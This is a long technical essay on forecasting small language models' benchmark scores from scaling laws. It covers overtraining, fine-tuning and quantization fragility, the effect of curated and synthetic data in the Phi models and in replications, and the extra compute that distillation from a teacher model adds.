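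Developers accept the extra training compute of overtraining because small models need less compute to run. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so Llama 3 8B needs roughly a tenth as much compute per token as the hypothetical 77B model. It took 2.9 × 10²³ more operations to train than the 60B model of equal loss, but it saves about 10¹¹ operations per token, so the savings offset the extra training after about 2.8 trillion tokens of use. Sardana and colleagues considered a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13B model and expects users to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7B model for longer to reach that quality would cut total compute by 17%.

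Smaller models also use less compute per attempt, which can improve their scores on tests that allow several attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compared models trained with the same amount of compute and let the smaller ones use the compute they saved per attempt to make more attempts. The best small overtrained models beat the compute-optimal ones on all eight tasks. A forecaster should therefore check whether a published score comes from one attempt or many before comparing it with the compute trend.

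### The error from assuming 20 tokens per parameter

The Chinchilla rule gives a training compute of 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for Llama 3 8B, but the model actually used 94 times as much. With the rule's figure, the Llama 2 curve for GSM8K predicts a score of 2%, which leaves a residual of +48 points and a compute multiplier of 85. With the actual compute, the residual is −2 points and the multiplier is 0.9.

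This error equals the actual number of training tokens per parameter divided by 20. It is 26 for phi-2, 43 for phi-3-mini and 50 for Gemma 3 4B. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) puts it at 44 for Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained on 8 trillion tokens.

Correcting the compute removes Llama 3 8B's apparent advantage but leaves phi-2's unchanged, because phi-2's multiplier of 39 was already calculated from the true token count. Overtraining makes phi-2's result slightly harder to explain, because by the Chinchilla coefficients, training at more than 500 tokens per parameter wasted about a fifth of its compute.

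Llama 3 8B did a little better than the formula suggests. Overtraining should have given it a multiplier of about 0.6 by the Chinchilla coefficients, and much less by the refit. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K after giving them the same extra training on similar tasks. They found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, and thought this noteworthy given what the Chinchilla formula implies. The effect of overtraining may be too small to see in benchmark scores. Meta may also have improved its data or methods enough in the intervening year to make up for it. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which explanation is right.

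### How well forecasts hold up far from the optimum

Gadre and colleagues tested whether small training runs can predict the loss of a heavily overtrained model. They trained 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They fitted their formula to five small runs, four with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 320, and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That model took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined, and the prediction was off by 0.7%.

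An error of 0.7% is small for a forecast of loss, but it is large relative to the effect of overtraining. By the Chinchilla coefficients, even Llama 3 8B has a loss only about 1% higher than that of a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute.

Gadre and colleagues also predicted benchmark results, using a second curve that relates loss to the share of questions a model gets wrong:

error = ε − k e^(−γL)

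where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. For the 1.4B model, the predicted average error rate over 17 benchmarks was within 3.6% of the real one. Single benchmarks were much less predictable. For a 6.9B model that was not overtrained, the predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by between 26% and 82%, depending on the training data.

Later work found that forecasts tend to overestimate the benefit of extra tokens. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, but more slowly than one would predict from runs with 100 or fewer. No version of their fit described the smallest model's longest runs well, which suggests that the formula is too simple at that extreme. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* reports the same bias in benchmark results. Two forecasting methods fitted to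 ordinary runs somewhat overestimated the performance of overtrained models, with average errors of 2.8% and 8.4%.

Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of runs. Many researchers fit scaling laws to models that all have the same number of tokens per parameter, say k. If α and β are equal, substituting D = kN gives

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

Such data can determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. One fit might attribute nearly all the loss to limited model size and another to limited training text. Both would match every model in the data but make very different predictions for an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

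Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the problem persists when the exponents are close but not equal, as they usually are. They trained about 1,900 small models. In 97% of comparisons, sets of runs that independently varied model size and token count predicted new models better than sets built on fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. Of 24 published experiments, 13 failed their test for a wide enough spread of ratios. The Chinchilla study and the full set of runs in Gadre and colleagues passed. Before applying a scaling law to an overtrained model, a forecaster should check that the runs used to fit it include some with far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

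### Fine-tuning and compression

The loss formula describes base models. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the base model already had, and several studies have examined whether it damages overtrained models more.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of longer training making a model worse after fine-tuning. It studied OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on conversations, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and 2% worse on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a version trained on half as much text. The researchers did not see this decline in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on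 up to 3 trillion tokens but had far fewer per parameter.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes this difficulty to "progressive sensitivity". In its experiments, adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models did more harm to the models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so at some point the extra damage outweighs what the base model gained from more text.

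A standard approximation makes this more precise. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by a distance d, the loss on the original training text rises by about

½ κ d²

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the move. High curvature, or sharpness, means that small changes to the parameters do a lot of damage.

Sharpness may depend less on the length of training than on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate toward the end of training. Large adjustments tend to push a model out of sharp regions, while small ones let it settle there. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked at SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of training. Forgetting rose suddenly when the learning rate started to fall. They conclude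 that the fall in learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives the problem, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

Under the usual recipe, token count does seem to affect how fragile a model is. In controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, models trained on more tokens were more fragile even though the learning rate was reduced to zero for every model. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that small models forgot more as their training grew from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens. Penalizing sharpness during training prevented most of this. For a 1-billion-parameter model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, using the method for only the last 50 billion reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

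Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, and the rounding causes some loss of ability. Kumar et al. (2024) and Ouyang et al. (2024) concluded that models trained on more text lose more. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping dispute this in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025). They measured quantization error throughout the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the error was nearly flat for about ten trillion tokens, then jumped when the learning rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model in separate runs of 10 billion to 100 billion tokens and found similar errors at the end of each run.

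If the learning rate is largely responsible for the damage from overtraining, developers can avoid much of it and still overtrain. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose learning rate never fell during pre-training. After fine-tuning, these models did better than models trained with the usual falling rate, including when overtrained, although the latter could look better beforehand.

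These effects lower a small model's score, so they can't explain why some small models beat the forecast, and they are too small to change the gaps much. They matter more to someone using base-model scores to forecast how a finished product will perform, because two models with equal base scores may differ by several points after fine-tuning or compression.

### When the developer doesn't publish the token count

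Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included only models with known token counts. This is the safest choice for fitting a trend, but it doesn't help someone assess a model such as Gemma 4 E2B, whose token count Google has not published.

One substitute is the range of tokens-per-parameter ratios in comparable models. Of the recent small models with published figures, Phi-4 had about 700 tokens per parameter, phi-3-mini about 870, Llama 3 8B about 1,900 and SmolLM3 about 3,700. For E2B's 2.3 billion effective parameters, that range gives 1.6 to 8.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, so any multiplier for E2B should come with an equally wide range. The Chinchilla rule would give 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well below the low end. Google also uses larger models to train its small ones, and estimates of token count don't capture the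 benefit of that.

Hardware figures can narrow the range when a developer gives both the number of chips and the length of the run. For phi-2, these figures imply a maximum of 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. Training runs often achieve 30% to 50% of the maximum, which for a model of phi-2's size would mean 0.7 to 1.1 trillion tokens. Phi-2 was actually trained on 1.4 trillion, so this estimate is too low by a factor of between 1.3 and 2, while the Chinchilla rule's estimate is too low by a factor of 26.

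A forecaster who knows a model's total compute may not gain much from also knowing how it was split between parameters and tokens. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller runs to predict the results of Pythia 12B, with and without separate figures for parameters and tokens. The separate figures did not significantly improve the prediction. But Pythia 12B had only 25 tokens per parameter, so the result may not apply to a model with 2,000.

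It can be more useful to turn the question around and calculate how many tokens would put the model on the trend. If C_eq is the compute at which the reference family would reach the model's score, the number is

D_eq = C_eq / 6N

and the true break-even figure is somewhat higher, because the formula ignores the cost of overtraining. For Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score, D_eq is about 14 trillion tokens. A forecaster who didn't know the real figure could see that this was plausible for a large company in 2024, and that overtraining might account for the whole gap. For phi-2, D_eq is 54 trillion tokens. Its 96 chips would have needed more than eleven months to process that much text even at full speed, and they ran for two weeks.

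## Estimating what better training data contributes

Overtraining can't explain phi-2's multiplier of 39 on GSM8K. Microsoft attributes it to better training data. The Phi reports contain much evidence for this, but Microsoft has not released the data behind them. Researchers elsewhere who changed only the data in their experiments mostly found smaller gains than the Phi scores imply.

### Phi-1, stage by stage

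Gunasekar and colleagues began with about 35 billion tokens of public Python code and programming questions. They read samples by hand and found files that made no sense without other files, files that only set constants, and useful algorithms that were hard to follow in badly documented functions. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for their educational value to someone learning to code, and trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. They used it to select about 6 billion tokens from the full collection.

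GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. Language models tend to repeat themselves when given the same prompt many times, so Microsoft varied the topic and intended reader in the textbook prompts and the function name in the exercise prompts. The first stage of training used the filtered code and the textbooks, and the short second stage used the exercises. Microsoft attributes the model's performance to the data partly because the architecture was conventional.

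Scores for a smaller version, with 350 million parameters, show what each kind of data added. For two models trained with the same compute, the S-curve from earlier turns a gain in score from s₁ to s₂ into a compute multiplier:

log₁₀ multiplier = (logit(s₂) − logit(s₁)) / k

The slope k has to come from a reference family. The table uses CodeGen, a family of code models (k = 0.62 on HumanEval), and Llama 2 (k = 1.07). Each multiplier is relative to the row above.

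| Training data for the 350M model | HumanEval | Multiplier, CodeGen slope | Multiplier, Llama 2 slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | – | – |
| Filtered code | 17.7% | 5 | 2.6 |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| The same, followed by exercises | 45% | 77 | 13 |

The multiplier for filtering is probably too low, because the model trained on filtered code had processed less than 40% as many tokens as the one trained on unfiltered code. The multiplier for the exercises is an extrapolation, since no model in either reference family reaches 45%.

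Even so, the exercises clearly contributed far more than the filtering and the textbooks put together. Each exercise, like each HumanEval problem, describes a short Python function for the model to complete, so some of the gain may come from practice with the test format. Gunasekar and colleagues report that after training on the exercises, phi-1 was also better at using libraries for games and graphical interfaces, which the exercises didn't include. They suggest that the exercises helped the model organize what it had already learned, but their evidence is a handful of worked examples.

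### Three versions of phi-1.5

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method from code to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text about them. They then trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models with phi-1's architecture: phi-1.5 on the synthetic text and phi-1's data, a web-only version on filtered web pages and code, and phi-1.5-web on a mixture of all these sources.

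| Benchmark | Web-only | phi-1.5 | phi-1.5-web | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9% | 44.4% | 44.9% | 43.4% |
| MMLU | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 45.3% |
| HellaSwag | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 57.1% |
| HumanEval | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| GSM8K | under 3% | 40.2% | 44.6% | 14.6% |

This comparison is the best evidence in the Phi series because all three versions have the same size and architecture. Replacing web text with synthetic text doubled the HumanEval score and added 13 points on WinoGrande, but made no difference on HellaSwag. The GSM8K gain looks so large partly because the Phi models answered by writing short programs.

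Filtering also seems to have helped without any synthetic text. Li and colleagues kept about 15% of a web collection, and their web-only model scored 32.9% on ARC-Challenge. Falcon-RW-1.3B, which trained on the whole collection, scored 28.2%. The two models scored about the same on WinoGrande.

The comparison does not hold compute fixed. Phi-1.5 processed 150 billion tokens and phi-1.5-web processed 300 billion, so phi-1.5-web's lead in programming may come partly from the extra training. Li and colleagues' compute table does not list the web-only model.

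### The advantage shrank as the Phi models grew

By 2024 Microsoft had turned these results into a general principle, which *Phi-3 Technical Report* calls the "data optimal regime". A small model can store only so much, so the developer should choose text that suits its size. Microsoft removed text such as the result of one Premier League match, which might be worth keeping for a very large model, to leave the small model more capacity for reasoning. Phi-3-mini has much the same structure as the Llama 2 models and uses the same tokenizer, so a new architecture is unlikely to explain its scores.

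Microsoft plotted MMLU error against model size for four Phi models and for Llama 2. From phi-1.5 to the 7-billion-parameter phi-3-small, the error rate falls by about 32% with each doubling in size, compared with 17% for Llama 2.

But the Llama 2 models all trained on 2 trillion tokens, while the Phi models' token counts rose from 150 billion to 4.8 trillion. Between phi-1.5 and phi-3-small, size grew about fivefold and compute about 170-fold. The Phi error rate fell by only 12% per doubling of compute, while Llama 2's still fell by 17%. On a plot against compute, the Phi line therefore starts far ahead of Llama 2's but is shallower.

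The same trend appears when the MMLU scores are converted into multipliers relative to Llama 2.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37.6% | 33 |
| phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 57.9% | 14 |
| phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 7.5 × 10²² | 68.8% | 10 |
| phi-3-small (7B) | 2.0 × 10²³ | 75.7% | 7 |
| phi-3-medium (14B) | 4.0 × 10²³ | 78.0% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 84.8% | 4.5 |

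These figures are rough because the scores come from different prompts, the phi-3 and Phi-4 scores include instruction tuning, and scores above 70% lie beyond the top of the Llama 2 curve. The later multipliers fell even though instruction tuning would normally raise them.

Microsoft noticed part of this at the time. Its plot stops at 7 billion parameters, but the company acknowledged in the accompanying text that scores on some benchmarks improved much less from 7B to 14B than from 3.8B to 7B. The MMLU gains were 2.3 and 6.9 points, respectively. Microsoft suggested that the data mixture needed more work to suit a 14B model.

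### Phi-4 and its successor

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why synthetic text might teach more per token. A person who has solved a mathematics problem on scrap paper may put the answer at the top of the written solution. A model trained on that text has to predict the answer before it sees any of the reasoning. A language model writing a solution generates each token from the tokens before it, so a student model trained on that solution can learn the steps in order.

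The Phi-4 Technical Report describes 50 broad types of synthetic data, totaling about 400 billion tokens. One method collected questions from websites and had a model answer each several times. It discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too vague if none did. Another method took existing code and generated instructions that might have led to it.

Abdin and colleagues ran several experiments to test how much synthetic text to use. In one, they trained partly trained models further, all on the same number of tokens. The models saw a fixed set of synthetic text either 4 or 12 times, and new web pages made up the rest. Those that saw the synthetic text 12 times scored higher on MMLU. The researchers also trained a 13B model only on synthetic text, repeating each source more than 20 times. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3-medium on HumanEval and 4.9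 points higher on competition mathematics, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

Abdin and colleagues based the final mixture on tests of 7B models trained on 1 trillion tokens each. They varied how three quarters of the tokens were split between synthetic text, web pages and rewritten web pages. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the best mixture they report, which was heavy in synthetic text, scored only 3 points higher than the worst, which split the tokens equally. All of these mixtures drew on Microsoft's carefully filtered data, so the result is little evidence of that data's value compared with ordinary web text. It does suggest that the exact proportions matter much less once a developer has such data.

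Phi-4's improvement over phi-3-medium is harder to interpret. The two models have the same number of parameters and nearly the same architecture, but Phi-4 trained on about twice as many tokens. Before instruction tuning, it was ahead by 3.0 points on MMLU, 10.3 on MMLU-Pro and 8.9 on competition mathematics. The Llama 2 curve predicts that this much extra compute would raise an MMLU score near 78% by more than 6 points, so compute alone could explain the MMLU gain.

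Microsoft's latest Phi report, *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), still calls data quality "the primary lever for model performance". Most of the data came from public collections of images with text. The researchers spent five to ten minutes reading samples from each collection, dropped the worst, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini to replace wrong answers and poor captions.

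One of their experiments tripled the amount of mathematics data used to train a 5B test model. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, the score fell from 37.4% to 36.0% when the training mix included a smaller amount of computer-use data, and rose from 37.3% to 38.9% when it included a larger amount. The experiment tested the quantity of data, not its quality, but it shows that changing the data can have a small and inconsistent effect.

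Aneja and colleagues contrast their 200 billion multimodal tokens with the more than 1 trillion used for rival models. Their model is built on Phi-4, so a compute estimate also has to include Phi-4's training. By the 6ND formula, training on the 200 billion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of the combined total. Aneja and colleagues also say Phi-4 was trained on 400 billion unique tokens, but that figure matches only its synthetic text. The sources in Abdin and colleagues' table add up to about 3.3 trillion.

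### What outsiders cannot check

Microsoft has not released the Phi data sets, so nobody outside the company can train another architecture on them, or train a Phi model on different data. Gunasekar and colleagues left out some details of how they generated their text, for proprietary reasons. Microsoft also changed the size, the number of tokens, the data and often the instruction tuning from one Phi model to the next, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed by comparing the models.

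Comparisons within a single report are better controlled, but the developers chose the benchmarks and knew them while designing the data. Part of any gain may also come from the stronger models that wrote or selected the text. The usual baseline is the developer's own version of ordinary data, which may be worse than what a competitor would use.

### Experiments that changed only the data

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest independent test of synthetic text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. The baseline was text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without quality filtering.

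Kang and colleagues used an open 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral to produce three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, questions and answers made from web pages, and textbooks on subjects taken from web pages. They then trained models on web text alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures of web and synthetic text.

The best results came from mixtures. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than models trained on web text alone. The models were the same size, so compute fell by the same factor. Rewritten pages on their own were no better than web text.

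A model trained only on textbooks had a notably higher loss than one trained on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but its advantage seemed to shrink as the models got larger. A mixture with two thirds textbooks did worse than plain web text.

Kang and colleagues also varied the model that did the rewriting. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful than text from a 3B one, but a 70B model gave no further improvement, and its Wikipedia-style text was worse. Gunasekar and colleagues had expected large gains from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to write their textbooks. Kang and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict that expectation, because they compared only rewritten web pages and measured only loss. Their comparison was also small, with 1B models trained on 5 billion tokens.

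A speed-up of 5 to 10 times can correspond to a fairly small difference in loss. By the Chinchilla coefficients, a 1B-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens would need five times as many tokens to lower its loss by about 5%. Most developers also filter their web text, so they already have some of the gain that Kang and colleagues measured.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) included filtering in a follow-up study, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 data sets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and 9 with synthetic text, and trained more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing near-duplicate pages saved much more compute than the amount of text removed would suggest. Selecting pages by PageRank, Google's original measure of how many other pages link to a page, worked no better than leaving the data unfiltered.

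The ranking of data sets also changed with scale, which matters more for forecasting. A filter that looked best in small runs could do worse than others in large ones, because better data changed both the height and the slope of the loss curve. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varied by orders of magnitude between data sets, so the rule of 20 tokens per parameter may not hold for a model like phi-2. The two studies share most of their authors and use the same three kinds of synthetic text, so neither independently confirms the other.

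### Why loss and benchmarks disagree about textbooks

Kang and colleagues found that training on textbooks alone was worse than training on web text, but phi-1.5, trained almost entirely on synthetic textbooks and code, easily beat its web-only version. The results differ partly because Kang and colleagues scored their models by loss on 15 collections of English text, including film subtitles, patents, court opinions and novels. They left out code and mathematics, where the Phi models had gained most.

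Loss counts every token equally, including those unrelated to reasoning. Kang and colleagues found that models did badly on tokens that were common in the test text but rare in their training data, such as double line breaks and stray words of Danish or Turkish. If a textbook-trained model's loss were 0.05 lower than another model's on 90% of tokens, but 1.0 higher on the 10% that are slang, foreign words and odd formatting, its average loss would be 0.055 higher, even though it predicted most of the text better. A multiple-choice science test would probably contain none of the tokens it predicts badly.

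The phi-1.5 results fit this explanation. Synthetic text helped on all six benchmarks except HellaSwag, which is the closest to plain text prediction because the model has to choose how an ordinary passage continues.

Li and colleagues also chose their textbook topics carefully, while Kang and colleagues took theirs from random web pages. One of the latter's sample outlines is for a ten-chapter textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training. Their result may therefore be a fair test of mass-produced textbooks but understate the value of Microsoft's.

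Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the relation between loss on ordinary text and performance on tasks more directly. They collected over 6,000 saved copies of models at different points in training. For each one they measured the loss on general text, L_text, and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, L_task. The two followed a curve of the form

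L_task ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where K and κ are fitted constants and the two E terms are the lowest losses a model can reach with that training data.

They then changed one feature of training at a time. The whole curve moved when they switched between FineWeb-Edu (web text selected for educational value), C4 (more ordinary web text) and The Pile (a mixture of many sources). Replacing Llama's architecture with Mamba, a very different design, hardly moved it. Model size, context length and optimizer settings also had little or no effect. So two models with the same loss on general text can perform differently on benchmarks if they were trained on different data, but they usually won't if they differ only in architecture.

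This supports Microsoft's claim that data can lift a model's benchmark results above what its loss would predict. But a lower loss on the correct answer does not guarantee a higher score. One of the Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, even though its loss followed the curve. Also, none of the three collections consisted of synthetic textbooks.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did measure benchmark scores in a more recent paper, *Beyond Rephrasing*. They generated 686,000 textbooks with a far more elaborate method than Kang and colleagues used. For each of about 15,000 subjects, their system retrieved source documents, grouped them by theme, planned a table of contents and wrote each section from the sources. They tested the books in mid-training, an extra stage after the main training run. The model had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one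 token, and books made up 8% of its 200 billion mid-training tokens.

Replacing natural books with the synthetic ones raised the average over 28 benchmarks by 1.09 points. Nearly all of the gain came from keeping each book whole. When the same synthetic text was split into separate sections, the average was only 0.07 points above natural books. Rewriting the source documents one by one scored 0.08 points below natural books. The whole books beat the separate sections on 22 of the 28 benchmarks, and they also beat natural books when Tao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3 8B. But each condition had only one run, so a one-point difference could be partly chance.

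### From experiments to a range

A forecast can use these results once each is converted into a compute multiplier. A speed-up in tokens at a fixed model size is already a compute multiplier. A gain in benchmark score can be converted with the logit formula or, for small gains in the middle of the range, with the slope of the curve. One point is equivalent to about 5% more compute on Llama 2's GSM8K curve and about 9% more on its MMLU curve.

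| Experiment | Comparison | Measured by | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunasekar and colleagues | filtered code and textbooks against unfiltered code | HumanEval | 4 to 9 |
| Li and colleagues | mostly synthetic text against filtered web text | MMLU | about 4 |
| Kang and colleagues | one third rewritten pages against unfiltered web text | loss | 5 to 10 |
| Abdin and colleagues | best against worst of their mixtures | average of 8 benchmarks | 1.2 to 1.3 |
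| Tao and colleagues | synthetic against natural books, 8% of mid-training | average of 28 benchmarks | 1.05 to 1.1 |

The phi-1 row leaves out the exercises because they resemble the test. The phi-1.5 row assumes that both models processed the same number of tokens. Its web-only score is so close to the guessing rate that a two-point error would change the multiplier to about 2 or 7.

Multiplying these figures together would overstate the combined gain from filtering and rewriting, because filtering removes bad pages that rewriting would otherwise repair.

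Next, adjust for the baseline. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, but a forecaster wants a comparison with a reference family such as Llama 2, whose developers had already curated their data. If multipliers are roughly constant,

multiplier over the reference family = multiplier over unfiltered text / the reference family's own multiplier over unfiltered text

If Llama 2's data contributed a factor of 2, Kang and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 10 becomes 2.5 to 5. Outsiders can only guess at that factor, because Meta did not release Llama 2's training data either.

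A reasonable estimate from this evidence is a multiplier between 2 and 10 for a small model with carefully made data, measured against Llama 2 on exam questions. The lower end assumes that the reference family's data was already good, and the upper end assumes that it was little better than raw web text. The middle of the range is the geometric mean, about 4.5, because multipliers combine by multiplication. The two ends of the range give very different scores. If the Llama 2 curve predicts 15% on GSM8K, a multiplier of 2 raises the prediction to 24%, and a multiplier of 10 raises it to 56%.

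Phi-2's multiplier on MMLU was 14, not far above the range, so better data could account for most of it. Its multipliers on GSM8K (39) and HumanEval (about 220) were far above the range. Of the data experiments here, only those on phi-1's exercises and on phi-1.5's code and arithmetic found effects that large. In both cases, a stronger model had written the training text, and the text resembled the test.

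### When the range does not transfer

Multipliers from small experiments may not hold for large models. Suppose the reference family's loss above the floor is K C^−γ and the new recipe's is K′ C^−γ′, with the same floor. Setting the two losses equal gives

multiplier(C) = (K/K′)^(1/γ) × C^(γ′/γ − 1)

If the new data lowers the curve without changing its slope, γ′ equals γ and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If it also changes the slope, as Ardalani and colleagues found, the multiplier changes with scale. With γ′ just 10% smaller than γ, a multiplier of 10 at 10²¹ FLOP shrinks to 4 at 10²⁵. If the better data has the steeper slope, the multiplier grows instead. The largest runs by Kang and colleagues took about 10²¹ FLOP, while Phi-2 took nearly 20 times as much and Phi-4 about 700 times as much. The falling MMLU multipliers of the Phi series suggest that the multiplier does shrink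 with scale.

The supply of good text sets another limit. Synthetic text other than rewritten web pages made up 40% of Phi-4's training tokens, but Microsoft had only 290 billion tokens of it, so the model went through it nearly 14 times. Abdin and colleagues saw no harm from slightly more than 20 passes, but a run on ten times as many tokens would need about 138 passes through the same stock. The developer of a larger model would need more text of the same quality and may not be able to produce it.

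The range also depends on when the reference models were made. Phi-2's multiplier was much smaller against the newer Qwen1.5 than against Llama 2. As filtering and synthetic text become standard, they improve the reference models too, so the multiplier reflects only what a new model's developer does beyond them. The experiment by Tao and colleagues may be a better guide for a forecast made today, because its baseline was a company's existing training mixture. A large effort to improve one part of that mixture added about a point.

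## Counting the help of a stronger teacher model

In the data experiments with the largest gains, a stronger model had written the training text. The formula C = 6ND omits that teacher model's compute, because N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens the student processes. Including the teacher's compute can double the total for a small model or make it several times larger, and some models that seemed efficient then perform about as well as the compute trend predicts.

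### How a teacher's ability reaches a student

A student can learn by matching its teacher's probabilities. In ordinary training, the target at each position is 100% for the token that actually came next and zero for all others. In this kind of distillation, the target is the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the loss at one position as

L = −Σ P_T(x) ln P_S(x)

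where the sum runs over every possible next token x, and P_T(x) and P_S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to it.

Suppose a training text reads "She poured the tea into the cup", and only three words could come last.

| Next word | Student's probability | Target in ordinary training | Target from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| pot | 25% | 0% | 25% |
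| shoe | 25% | 0% | 5% |

Ordinary training lowers the probabilities of "pot" and "shoe" equally, because neither was the next word. The teacher's target lowers "shoe" and leaves "pot" unchanged, so the student learns from one sentence that tea goes into pots more often than into shoes. The distillation loss here is 0.70 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.05 × 1.39 ≈ 0.90. Its minimum, about 0.75, occurs when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a similar example in which a teacher looking at a picture of a dog assigns 6% to "wolf" and one in ten billion to "turtle". From this, the student learns that dogs look more like wolves than turtles.

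The other route is to train the student on text the teacher wrote. The student learns only from the tokens the teacher chose, but the developer needs only the teacher's output and can request text on any subject. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, call this "pseudo" or black-box distillation, and say it is popular because many powerful models are proprietary.

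Both routes use compute that 6ND omits. A teacher with N_T parameters needs about 2N_T·D operations to supply probabilities for D tokens. Relative to the student's own training, that is

2N_T·D / 6N_S·D = N_T / 3N_S

A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the training compute. If the teacher writes training text instead, it uses 2N_T FLOP for each token it writes, however many times the student trains on that token. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5, which wrote about 1.2 billion tokens for phi-1. If it had the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, writing those tokens took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as much as training phi-1. Both methods also depend on the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

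### What developers have disclosed

Developers increasingly use distillation to pretrain the best small models, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They rarely publish what the same model would have scored without a teacher.

| Student | Teacher | Student's training tokens | Comparison without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | a larger model, not named | 2 trillion | yes, on a 2B test model |
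| Gemma 2 9B | apparently Gemma 2 27B | 8 trillion | none at this size |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | not named | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | none |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | up to 9 trillion | none |
| Gemma 4 E2B | not given | not given | none |

The most useful of these comparisons is for Gemma 2. Google trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens with and without a 7B teacher, and the teacher raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. Google also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The same 7B teacher lowered it from 23 to 21 for a student with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 for one with 400 million, and from 17 to 15 for one with 1 billion, so the benefit did not shrink as the students grew.

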